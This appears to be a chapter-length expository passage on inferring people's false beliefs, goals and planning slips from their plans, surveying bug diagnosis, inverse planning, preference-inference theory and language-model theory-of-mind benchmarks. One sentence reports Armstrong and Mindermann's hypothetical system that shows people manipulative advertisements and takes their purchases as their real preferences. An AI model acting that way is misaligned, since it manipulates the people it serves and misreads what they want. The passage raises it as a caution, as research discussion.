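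Brown and colleagues concluded that students follow procedures remarkably well, but often follow the wrong ones. They called such a systematic error a bug. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get 14222 for 15300 − 9522. To find bugs automatically, they divided each skill into small procedures, such as borrowing from the next column or looking up the difference between two digits. Each procedure had a correct version and, on average, two or three faulty ones. Their program swapped in faulty versions, alone or in combination, and worked through the student's exercises to see which versions reproduced the student's answers.

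Different bugs can produce the same answer, and Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY to give teachers practice in telling them apart. The computer played a student with a bug, and the players set it sums until they thought they knew the bug. One team began with the answer 17 + 5 = 13. After setting a few similar sums, they decided that whenever a column came to ten or more, the student added the two digits of the total together, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 3. Their rule gave 51 for 21 + 39, but the student answered 15. When they tried a less similar sum, 51 + 1707, the student answered 21. All these answers fit a student who adds up every digit in the problem. The team's first sums could not reveal this because the two rules give the same answers to sums of that kind.

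Brown and VanLehn report in *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs* that analysing the work of thousands of students with BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. The catalogue is much longer than any list of hypotheses Omar or Bob considered, but people still had to define each bug in advance. Brown and colleagues give the example of a student who writes nines that he later misreads as sevens. A program will not find this bug unless somebody has included copying out the sum as a step that can go wrong.

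Later researchers tried to generate bugs instead of listing them. Brown and VanLehn's *Repair Theory* set out to use a description of a skill to predict which systematic errors students would make in learning it. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, built a system that infers from a student's answers how he has wrongly combined basic skills, so nobody has to specify the faulty procedures by hand. More recently, *Automated Identification of Logical Errors in Programs* (2025) extended automatic diagnosis to programming students and reported that its framework captured their logical errors accurately. A computer program resembles a proposed plan, since the student writes out the steps before any of them runs. But finding the faulty step is not enough to identify a false belief, because the student may have misunderstood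 what a command does or may have been careless.

Some errors don't follow a rule. *Strategy Profiles in Solving Algebra Word Problems*, a study of Chinese students, classified about 35 per cent of seventh-graders and 20 per cent of eighth-graders as apparently guessing on one type of problem. Others used a mixture of strategies. An observer who insisted on finding a bug in their work would attribute to them a rule they weren't following.

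### Checking the inference against what people say they believe

A bug catalogue lets a program find procedures that match a student's work, but it doesn't give the probability of each one. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, used Bayes' rule to calculate such probabilities. Each hypothesis is a possible version of T, the learner's beliefs about what each action does. The observer knows the learner's goal. The prior can reflect which misconceptions are common, and the likelihood comes from a softmax-rational planner that uses T.

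In a test of the model, 25 people learned to fly a simulated spaceship by pressing unfamiliar buttons. Each button usually moved the ship either a fixed distance in one direction or in a random direction. The participants alternated between trying out buttons and planning flights. When planning, they had to enter a whole series of button presses to take the ship from one place to another, and they could use menus to show what they thought each button did. In 73 per cent of flight plans, the model's most probable explanation matched the participant's stated beliefs about the buttons used.

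Of the experiments on human beliefs discussed so far, this one comes closest to someone proposing a plan, because the participants committed to all the steps in advance. The researchers could also compare the inferred beliefs with what the participants said, not just with the opinions of other observers. A longer paper, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports that the model recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. The task was very simple, though, since a button could do only a few things.

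Some of the errors may have been unavoidable. If a participant wants to move the ship one space right and one space up, and enters button A and then button B, the plan doesn't show which button he thinks goes right. Rafferty and colleagues found that in ambiguous cases the model tended to give similar probabilities to all the explanations that fitted. Someone who saw only the most probable explanation would not have known that it was little better than a guess.

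The researchers also applied the model to data from 127 students in seven schools who played an educational game. In the game, students play a microbe and buy mitochondria and chloroplasts to help it survive. The model used each student's purchases on one level to infer how many mitochondria and chloroplasts the student thought were needed. These inferred beliefs predicted students' results on a later test of the subject. Students who, by the model's estimate, thought they needed moderate numbers did best. This fits the game, where a microbe needs both but wastes resources if it has too many. The test measured general understanding, so it supports the inferences only indirectly.

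### Using the result to teach

In algebra, a student can go wrong because he has learned a false rule, because he makes arithmetical errors, or because he chooses unhelpful steps. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, inferred all three from worked solutions to equations. Their model includes four false rules:

- The student moves a term to the other side without changing its sign, so x + 3 = 5 becomes x = 5 + 3.
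- He multiplies by a coefficient when he should divide, so 2x = 6 becomes x = 12.
- He multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2 + 5x) becomes 6 + 5x.
- He combines unlike terms, so 1 + 3x becomes 4x.

A fifth number measures how often the student calculates correctly. The sixth, β, represents planning ability, and the model estimates it separately for each student. When a student knows the rules but chooses steps poorly, the model can therefore attribute the choice to planning. It can do this because it uses many equations, which let it distinguish a student who forgets to change a sign once from one who never changes it.

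They then tested whether the diagnosis helped people learn. Of 200 adults recruited online, 164 completed three sessions on different days. In the first, they solved 24 equations and took a multiple-choice test. In the second, they watched a short video about one skill and practised it. One group was taught the skill that the model identified as each person's weakest, excluding planning, which had no lesson. The other group received one of the five lessons at random. In the third session, everyone solved another 24 equations and took a similar test.

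Participants improved overall, but those who received the targeted lesson did not improve reliably more than those who received a random one. A difference was hard to detect because one in five random lessons would also cover the person's weakest skill, and someone who is weak in several skills can benefit from several lessons. People did improve reliably more when their lesson covered a skill they were far from mastering than when it covered one they had already mastered, so the diagnosis was good enough to identify lessons people didn't need.

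Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, reports that feedback based on inferred beliefs made learning more efficient in laboratory experiments. *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning* found that the algebra model's assessments were consistent with those of experienced teachers. According to the same paper, the main obstacle to using the method in a new subject is that someone must first describe the misunderstandings students might have. To reduce this work, researchers combined inverse planning with an existing model of errors in fraction arithmetic. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths used this combination in *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning* to infer which false rules a student favours.

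### From watching someone act to hearing a plan

Ruth's plan for the pump gives Omar far less evidence than Reddy and colleagues had. Their algorithm used 45 landings by each player and 1,000 attempts at each task in the simulations, while Omar has three steps towards one goal. He can conclude that Ruth thinks the bridge will bear the truck, but he can't estimate a quantity, such as how much weight she thinks it will bear. With so little evidence, he needs a short list of likely mistakes or a strong prior.

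In other respects his task is easier. Ruth has told him what she wants, and she chose all her steps in advance, whereas a Lunar Lander player makes corrections after seeing what happens. If she plans to unload the pump at the clinic straight after driving over the bridge, she must expect the truck to have arrived. Omar therefore has to follow the plan according to her beliefs, because according to his own the truck never gets past the first barrier.

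The prior that Reddy and colleagues used would need changes to work for the depot. It would rule out the belief that loading a pump opens a bridge, since no real action at the depot does that. But for the same reason, it would also rule out the belief that a truck can cross a bridge that is closed to trucks, and the Fetch operator's belief that the robot can safely drive with its arm out. A more useful prior would let people expect an action to do what it really does under other conditions, as when a truck crosses an open bridge. Pollack's rule about missing conditions already had this form, though without probabilities.

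Omar can still use the remedy of watching several tasks. He could look at Ruth's earlier plans, provided her beliefs haven't changed since (Reddy and colleagues also assume that the person's beliefs stay the same). Or he could choose a new task that would distinguish between the explanations, as the BUGGY players eventually did. Rafferty's dissertation includes a method for designing games on this principle, and the best designs revealed up to twice as much about what players knew as an uninformed design. Omar could ask Ruth how she would send a truck across another river, where the only nearby bridge has a "no trucks" sign that she passes every day. If she plans a detour, she understands the restriction, and her mistake about the first bridge is probably that she thinks it is open.

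## Telling a false belief from an unusual goal or a planning slip

Omar can learn from Ruth's plan for a second river because he takes it for granted that she wants the pump to arrive and has thought about the route. An observer often knows less than that. Suppose that Nadia and Felix have to attend a meeting in another city, and Nadia proposes taking the train. Felix knows of a flight that is faster and cheaper. He can think of three explanations:

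- Nadia has a false belief. She thinks that no airline flies there.
- She has a goal that Felix did not expect. She knows about the flight, but she dislikes flying and wants to avoid it.
- She has slipped in planning. She usually takes the train to meetings and has not looked for flights.

If Nadia had not looked for a flight and Felix asked her whether there was one, she would say that she didn't know. She stopped searching for a plan too early, but she holds no false belief about the flight.

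In all three cases she would very probably propose the train, say with probability 0.95. As with ignorance and a lapsed allergy in Alice's case, the plan then can't help Felix choose between the explanations, so he has to rely on his priors. Suppose he starts with 5 per cent for the false belief, 10 for the dislike and 20 for not having looked. The remaining 65 per cent is for the possibility that Nadia knows about the flight and doesn't mind flying, in which case she would propose the train only 2 per cent of the time. After hearing the plan, he should think it 55 per cent likely that she has not looked. Their colleague Priya once sat next to Nadia on a rough flight, so she starts with 60 per cent for the dislike and only 15 for Nadia knowing about the flight and not minding flying. She should end at 70 per cent for the dislike. If Nadia proposes the train for the same trip every month,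 neither of them will learn any more about which of the three explanations is right.

### Preferences, planning and Occam's razor

Felix could not settle the matter from Nadia's behaviour alone, even if he knew what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. The planner p turns R into a policy π, which is what she does in each situation, so p(R) = π. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Of Felix's three explanations, only the dislike of flying is about R.

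Their basic theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward. Nadia's behaviour is therefore compatible with her having any goal.

Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and the natural remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair, and they give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

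- Nadia wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she never looks further ahead.
- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always picks the action she wants least.

A program for any of these absurd explanations needs little more than a description of Nadia's behaviour. No explanation that fits can be much simpler, because applying its p to its R must produce that behaviour, so the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing both halves of the true explanation gives another of about the same complexity, in which Nadia wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans in a way that reliably works against that goal.

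The proof assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and how the world works, which makes the result stronger because no further observation could help. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function take little code. In a language invented for the purpose, the true explanation could have the shortest program. The claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a full account of a person's planning must include many details, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. If the conjecture is false, the true and absurd explanations tie on simplicity, which is not much better for Felix.

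The theorem is less limiting when someone states a goal. If Nadia says that she wants to arrive by noon as cheaply as possible, and Felix believes her, he knows enough about R to rule out the explanations that she dislikes flying or wants nothing. He still doesn't know p, so he can't tell whether she thinks there is no flight or hasn't looked. The theorem also still applies, because stating a goal is itself behavior that Felix has to interpret. To do so, he has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their goals.

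Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. It concerns what people are likely to want, or what counts as planning reasonably well, and no amount of observation can establish it. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and conclude that people must share such assumptions. Felix can make the problem manageable by assuming that Nadia has one of two or three ordinary goals and one of a few ordinary planning faults.

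### Temptation as a rival explanation

Evans and colleagues built a model on assumptions of this kind to infer a person's preferences together with his beliefs, how random his choices are, and how prone he is to temptation.

They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $110 is worth $3.44 today and the $100 is worth $3.23, so he prefers to wait for the $110. Once the 30 days have passed, he prefers the $100. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route to avoid the temptation.

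In one of their examples, a man sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the shop was nearer to where he started, and he would have gone there if he had wanted donuts all along and known about both branches. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people either this path or the sophisticated detour. These people had already seen the man choose the café and knew that he was well informed, and they rated explanations involving temptation highest. Another 31 people saw the donut path without this background and wrote their own explanations. Evans and colleagues report that false beliefs and preferences ranked above temptation in this group. The man might not have known that the nearer branch was open, or he might have preferred the one he visited. The model ranked the same three explanations highest.

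In a further experiment, 50 people saw the man eat at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, because temptation could explain the donuts. A version without temptation inferred that he preferred donuts. Of the participants, 54 per cent (plus or minus 7 points) chose the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but it is also compatible with an even split. The result does suggest that people don't simply count choices. Felix shouldn't simply count Nadia's choices either, since ten train journeys are poor evidence that she likes trains if she has never compared them with anything.

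### Planners who stop searching early

Someone who has not looked for a flight is a planner whose search ended too soon. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model this kind of search. Like the agent with the single-use keys, theirs plans a little way ahead, acts and then plans again. The model draws the length of each search at random, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely. Within a search, the agent usually explores promising states first. It picks a state s with probability

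P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ),

where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal, and a larger γ makes the search more erratic. The agent's errors therefore come mainly from planning and not from random missteps.

This changes how an observer interprets a detour. In one maze, an agent walks past a key it needs for the blue gem, then goes back for the key. A softmax-rational observer model still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent had turned round, because in that model, undoing an earlier step counts as ordinary noise. The limited-search model switched to the blue gem, as people did. In this pilot, which had only eight people and used ten paths, six of them with detours or failures, the limited-search model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with those of human observers, compared with 0.51 for the softmax-rational model.

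Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on paths that five people had produced. With three quarters of a path visible, it ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of cases in the mazes and 73 per cent in a block-stacking task. It did worse with some simulated agents whose planning differed from its assumptions. In the block task, its accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agents used a much cruder estimate of their distance from the goal. The researchers attributed the drop partly to how random such behaviour is.

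Alanqary and colleagues added confused goals and unintended actions to this model. Its inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people in the maze task and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the spelling task. In the mazes, versions that left out either planning errors or unintended actions did badly on paths with the kind of mistake they left out. In the spelling task, however, a softmax-rational model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans. The researchers suspect that these mistakes looked like random slips because they added only one or two actions.

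The participants were much better at inferring goals than at diagnosing mistakes. When Alanqary and colleagues asked afterwards, 81 per cent had noticed a mistake in the mazes when there was one, and 70 per cent had in the spelling task. But they correctly identified unintended actions only 20 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to help the agent reach the gem hardly needs the diagnosis, but Felix does, because what he should say to Nadia depends on what went wrong.

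These two models assume that the agent and the observer share a model of the environment, so they can't represent a false belief that no airline flies to the city. Using either one, Felix would have to explain her proposal as the result of a short search or an unusual goal. In the food-truck model, the student can be wrong about the trucks, but there is no limit on how far ahead he plans. To compare all three of Felix's explanations, an observer would need a single model that includes false beliefs, unusual goals and limited search.

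The observer may also fail to consider every good plan. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) showed 47 people part of the path of an agent that was collecting coloured parts, and asked which of four objects it wanted to build. A model that considered every way of building each object correlated with their answers at 0.77, and one that favoured the plans easiest to predict from the path so far correlated at 0.92. The first model fitted people's answers less well when the agent had more parts left to collect, and therefore more ways to continue. The gap between the models is probably smaller in everyday cases, because Nakahashi and Yamada designed the tasks to make them disagree. Still, an observer who has overlooked a good plan can mistake someone's choice of it for evidence of a different goal. Nadia may have worked out that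 the airport is an hour from the meeting and that they would have to pay for a taxi. If so, the train is the better plan for the goals Felix assumed she had, and he made a mistake in comparing the plans.

### How much a wrong model of the person matters

Every model described so far leaves something out, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of behaviour will ever be free of error. An observer therefore needs to know whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goal.

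Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, in tasks with continuous actions such as steering, even a tiny error in the observer's model of how a person behaves could lead the observer to get that person's reward function badly wrong. But the proof relies on a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

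For the encouraging result, they assume that a person's choices respond to her preferences in a regular way. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding turns her away from vanilla, making it more rewarding still should not turn her back. Under this assumption, called strong log-concavity,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π*, π̃)].

Here θ* is the set of numbers that describes what she wants, and θ̃ is the observer's estimate of it. D measures how far her actual choice probabilities, π*, are from the probabilities π̃ that the observer's model predicts. The constant c depends on how strongly the assumption holds. A better model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error.

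If her choices differ from the model only because she has a false internal dynamics model, the average of D is at most

2|A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, γ the discount on later rewards, and Δ the largest difference between what she and the observer's model expect to follow from an action. So a slightly false belief can do only limited harm to the inference. The limit may be a loose one, though. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9, it is 1,000 times Δ.

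The errors were much milder in Hong and colleagues' experiments. They simulated people who underestimated how often they would move in an unintended direction on a grid, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as this belief became less accurate. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the observer's model of the players from a near-perfect player towards this imitation, the observer's estimates of where the players wanted to land steadily improved.

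Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems do not have, and never establish how often log-concavity holds. They also reject Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which choice is best, while two sets of very small rewards can be numerically close and still make opposite choices best. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank the available policies.

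Part of the disagreement is about how much the observer has to infer. The experiments by Hong and colleagues had one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function the observer considers possible. Felix's situation is closer to the experiments, because he is choosing among a few ordinary goals. The theorems matter more for a system that tries to learn everything a person values from her behaviour.

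The kind of error also matters. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrongly modeling someone's irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality did. In their example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer who models her as softmax-rational assumes she can see both, and so infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other.

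*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she is effectively unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the best option she has is the worst of those the robot assumes she has, and the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. An observer who assumes that Nadia compared the train with the flight would make the same kind of mistake and infer that she likes trains.

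### Evidence that separates the explanations

Felix can find out more if he looks for evidence that the three explanations predict differently.

| What Felix learns | She thinks there is no flight | She dislikes flying | She has not looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says that only time and money matter | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| She compared fares and flew to another city last month | Likely | Unlikely | Less likely |
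| She mentions a flight to a third city but still plans to go there by train | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| She switches to the flight when he tells her about it | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |

A stated goal is useful only if it is specific. "I want to get to the meeting" is compatible with all three explanations.

Other plans by the same person help because each explanation predicts that a different set of them will be affected. If Nadia is wrong about one route, she will plan normally for the others. A dislike of flying should affect every trip on which she could fly, and a habit of not looking should affect every trip she normally makes by train. The useful plans are those for which the explanations predict different choices, such as a trip for which Nadia certainly knew about a flight. Seeing several tasks also helps an observer learn how someone thinks a machine responds.

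If Felix has no record of such trips, he can create a similar situation by telling her about this flight. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example that shows why this can work. A player holds a very strong hand and can lose only if her opponent has two particular cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. The call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice one could tell the goals apart by watching what she does when she knows his cards. If she knew that his hand was weaker, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted to flatter him.

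Suppose Felix now thinks his three explanations are equally likely and has ruled out everything else. He tells Nadia about the flight. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she will keep to the train if she dislikes flying, but only a 10 per cent chance if she thought there was no flight or hadn't looked. If she keeps to the train, the probability that she dislikes flying rises to 82 per cent. If she switches, it falls to 5 per cent, and the other two explanations rise to 47 per cent each.

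The test therefore distinguishes an unusual goal from a false belief or a planning slip, but it can't tell a false belief from a slip. Nadia's reply might help to tell them apart, as Alice's could. A reply like "I didn't think to check" would suggest a slip. The test also relies on the normative assumption that someone who learns of a better way to get what she wants will usually take it.

### When telling her the fact does not settle it

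Nadia may stick with the train even though she has nothing against flying. She may not believe Felix, or she may think he is looking at last year's timetable. She may have a second false belief, such as that the airport is three hours from the meeting, so correcting the first doesn't change her plan. Or she may have already bought the tickets. In each case, Felix would wrongly conclude that she dislikes flying. He can guard against this by asking what she thinks would happen if they flew, though asking questions has its own drawbacks.

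She may also switch to the flight even though she hates flying, because Felix is her manager or she doesn't want to seem difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more troubling version, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. If Felix makes the flight sound irresistible, he can infer little from her agreement about what she wanted.

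If Felix is wrong about the flight, Nadia may give up a sound plan because she trusts him. She would react just as if he had corrected a false belief, and Felix would become more confident in his mistake. He should check the timetable before he tells her.

Some false beliefs also persist after the person is told the truth. The Lunar Lander players may have underestimated gravity, but telling them that it was stronger than they thought would not necessarily have changed how they steered. The test works best for a fact that someone can state and use in planning, such as whether a flight exists.

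Finally, Felix can run this test only once for each fact. After Nadia learns about the flight, her later plans for the same trip can't show whether she had thought there was none or had never looked. If he needs to know which it was, he has to ask her before he mentions the flight.

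## How well language models infer beliefs from plans

Felix could think of three explanations for Nadia's plan because he knows that some people hate flying and that busy people don't always compare fares. SPIRIT, Pathfinder and the food-truck model could use only the information that researchers had written down for them. A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a vast amount of it. In the process, it picks up a good deal about nervous flyers, closed bridges and penicillin allergies without anyone writing rules. It could therefore suggest explanations for almost any plan.

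It is harder to find out how often a language model would settle on the right belief, because the best-known tests measure a different skill. In these tests, as in the Sally–Anne test, the model is told what someone has and hasn't seen and has to predict what she believes or what she will do. Omar has to infer what Ruth believes from what she proposes to do.

### A test that runs in both directions

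Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built a test called BigToM that includes both kinds of question. All its stories have the same structure. Someone wants something, sees how things stand and forms a belief, and then an event changes the situation. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Because the parts are always the same, the researchers can leave one out and ask about it:

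- Forward belief: the story says whether Noor saw the swap, and the model has to say what she thinks is in the pitcher.
- Forward action: the story says whether she saw the swap, and the model has to say what she will do next.
- Backward belief: the story says what she does next but not whether she saw the swap, and the model has to say what she thinks is in the pitcher.

In a backward story about a pearl diver, an octopus opens an oyster that turns out to be empty, and the diver then swims down to collect it, presumably because she thinks it contains a pearl. In the matching true-belief version, she does something that makes sense only if she knows the oyster is empty.

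GPT-4 filled in the details of 200 stories, and the researchers made 25 versions of each. Every question has two possible answers, and a model gets credit for a false-belief question only if it also answers the matching true-belief question correctly. Without this rule, a model that missed the swap would get credit for understanding that Noor didn't know about it.

Without a worked example, GPT-4 answered both versions correctly for 90 to 97 per cent of forward belief questions and 79 to 90 per cent of forward action questions, but for only 40 per cent of backward belief questions. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The other models of the time generally scored below chance on the backward questions, so they attributed the wrong belief fairly consistently.

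People found the backward questions hard too. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the belief was true and 72 per cent when it was false. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the person had noticed the change. If people's errors on the two versions were independent, they would get both right about 59 per cent of the time. The participants had seen an example, and GPT-4, when also given one, got both right in about half of cases. With an example that spelled out the reasoning, it reached 58 to 65 per cent, although the researchers caution that a model can solve most items by copying the pattern of that reasoning. On this rough comparison, GPT-4 did slightly worse than people or about as well, depending on the example.

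GPT-4's mistakes also depended on whether the story stated the person's original belief. When it did, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 53 to 77 per cent, but accuracy on true ones fell from 86 to 62. GPT-4 seems to have tended to repeat the stated belief, whatever the person did next. A system with this tendency would do badly in a long conversation. If Ruth said on Monday that the bridge was open and on Wednesday proposed a detour, the system might still infer that she thought the bridge was open.

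GPT-4 is more than three years old, so these scores are out of date. BigToM's backward questions are also easier than Omar's problem in one respect, because they give two beliefs to choose from, one of which is right. Omar had to think of the possibilities himself, and he came up with nine.

### Judging what someone did

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can infer what a person believes and then use that inference, using 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "believe", so the model has to work out that shoppers can't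 see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all accepted.

The latest version of the study covers 21 models, up to GPT-5 from 2025. GPT-5 and the other leading models were right more than 95 per cent of the time about what people like Mary knew. Most of them did far worse at predicting what she would do next, and scores for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by at least 30 per cent. The exception was o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers and scored 84 per cent on these predictions. GPT-5 can also reason at length, so doing so isn't enough by itself.

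Models generally did even worse on judgement. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 93 per cent on awareness, 41 on behaviour and 22 on judgement. Guessing would score 50, so it must usually have answered that Mary was wrong to buy the chips, even though it could also answer that she did not know about the mould. Bob would make the same mistake if he knew that Alice had never heard of the allergy and still called her reckless. A system that made this mistake about a user's plan would judge the user careless when they were only uninformed.

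The awareness question also gives the model a hint by mentioning the mould. A request based on a false belief contains no such hint. When Ruth asks for help loading the truck, the system has to notice for itself that she seems not to know about the bridge. A score above 95 per cent on awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model would catch the false premise in her request. The behaviour question is a closer match, because the model has to work out for itself that Mary's knowledge matters.

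*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measures how much difference a hint makes, using the same stories and three small models that anyone can download. Without a hint, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4 per cent on awareness, 28.9 on behaviour and 26.2 on judgement. Gu and colleagues had found about 88 per cent on awareness for the same model, so the scores depend partly on how researchers obtain the answers. The behaviour score rose to 63.2 per cent when the prompt included a reminder of the character's state of mind, and to 69.7 when the researchers also adjusted a small part of the model using an answered question from a related story. Much of the original failure evidently came from not retrieving the belief when it was needed.

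Help that improved a model's answers to one kind of question could worsen its answers to another. When the prompt included an answered example instead of a reminder, Llama's score on behaviour rose to 66 per cent, but its score on judgement fell to 14 per cent. Another model, GPT-oss-20B, reached 73 per cent on behaviour when given examples from different kinds of story, but only 42 per cent on judgement, which is worse than guessing.

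The gap between recognising a belief and using it also varies between tests. On the OpenToM benchmark, Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 percentage points. On another benchmark, which tracks changes in people's mental states, one model was better at reasoning about the changes than at identifying the states. Mary's story may be especially difficult because the mould is its most striking detail, and a model has to disregard it to interpret the purchase from her point of view.

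### Other people's calendars

In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-6.1 Sol and three smaller ones. They chose tasks where a computer can check every answer.

In the household task, simulated people move around a house, pick up and put down objects, and send each other messages. The model reads about everything that happens, then has to say where each person thinks each object is and where that person would go to fetch it.

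In the calendar task, five people must fit five meetings into sixteen time slots. They share their calendars at the start. Two of them then learn that they can't move a commitment they had thought was flexible, and this news reaches either the whole group or only a go-between. The model must say what each person now believes about everyone's calendar. It must also produce the best set of meetings according to one person's beliefs, even if the real calendars rule it out.

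| Percentage correct | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household: what each person believes | 71.2 | 99.4 | 94.7 |
| Household: the same, with each person's evidence pointed out | 92.3 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Household: where a person would go for an object | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.9 |
| Household: the same, with the beliefs supplied | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Calendar: what each person believes | 100 | 97.0 | 92.8 |
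| Calendar: the best plan by one person's beliefs | 68.9 | 100 | 81.0 |
| Calendar: the same, with the beliefs supplied in symbols | 81.3 | 100 | 80.7 |

Scoring was stricter in the calendar task than in the household task. The model's inference about a person's beliefs counted as correct only if it got all 80 calendar entries right, whereas each household object counted separately.

The household task is a good test of whether a model can distinguish what a person believes from what is true, because in about half of its 2,852 entries the person either didn't know where the object was or had an outdated idea. Claude was wrong about 36 per cent of the entries where a person had learned nothing new, but only 8 per cent of those where the person's belief had changed. It may have assumed that people knew what it had read itself, although the error rates don't show which wrong answers it gave.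 GPT had the opposite weakness, with error rates of 4 per cent on the first kind of entry and 16 per cent on the second. If an observer like Omar wrongly assumes that Ruth has kept up with the news, he will miss her false belief, and if he overlooks that she has read this morning's notice, he will correct a mistake she no longer makes.

The calendar results suggest that planning is another difficulty. In cases where Yin and colleagues could compare the two answers directly, Claude got everyone's beliefs right every time but found the best plan in only 67.9 per cent. GPT did no better when it was given the correct beliefs, so its trouble was with planning.

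Planning matters even for an observer who only wants to infer a belief, because they may reject the true explanation if they are wrong about what plan it would lead to. The calendar task probably exaggerates this problem, since it accepts only the best arrangement, and recognising a reasonable plan is usually easier than finding the best one. Gemini had no trouble with either, at least for five meetings.

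A correct prediction doesn't show that a model has understood the person. GPT correctly predicted where someone would go for an object 183 times, but in 70 of those cases it had made at least one mistake about people's beliefs. Some of these mistakes were surely irrelevant, because a person's choice may depend on what she thinks about a single object. In 26 cases, Gemini got every belief right but still predicted the wrong place.

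### Inference or familiar patterns

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether scores like these reflect an ability to infer beliefs or only familiarity with the tests. The psychologist Michal Kosinski made the best-known argument that models have the ability. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), he found that GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent of false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old. The obvious objection is that language models learn from text that includes the Sally–Anne test and its many variants. For a 2024 paper, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

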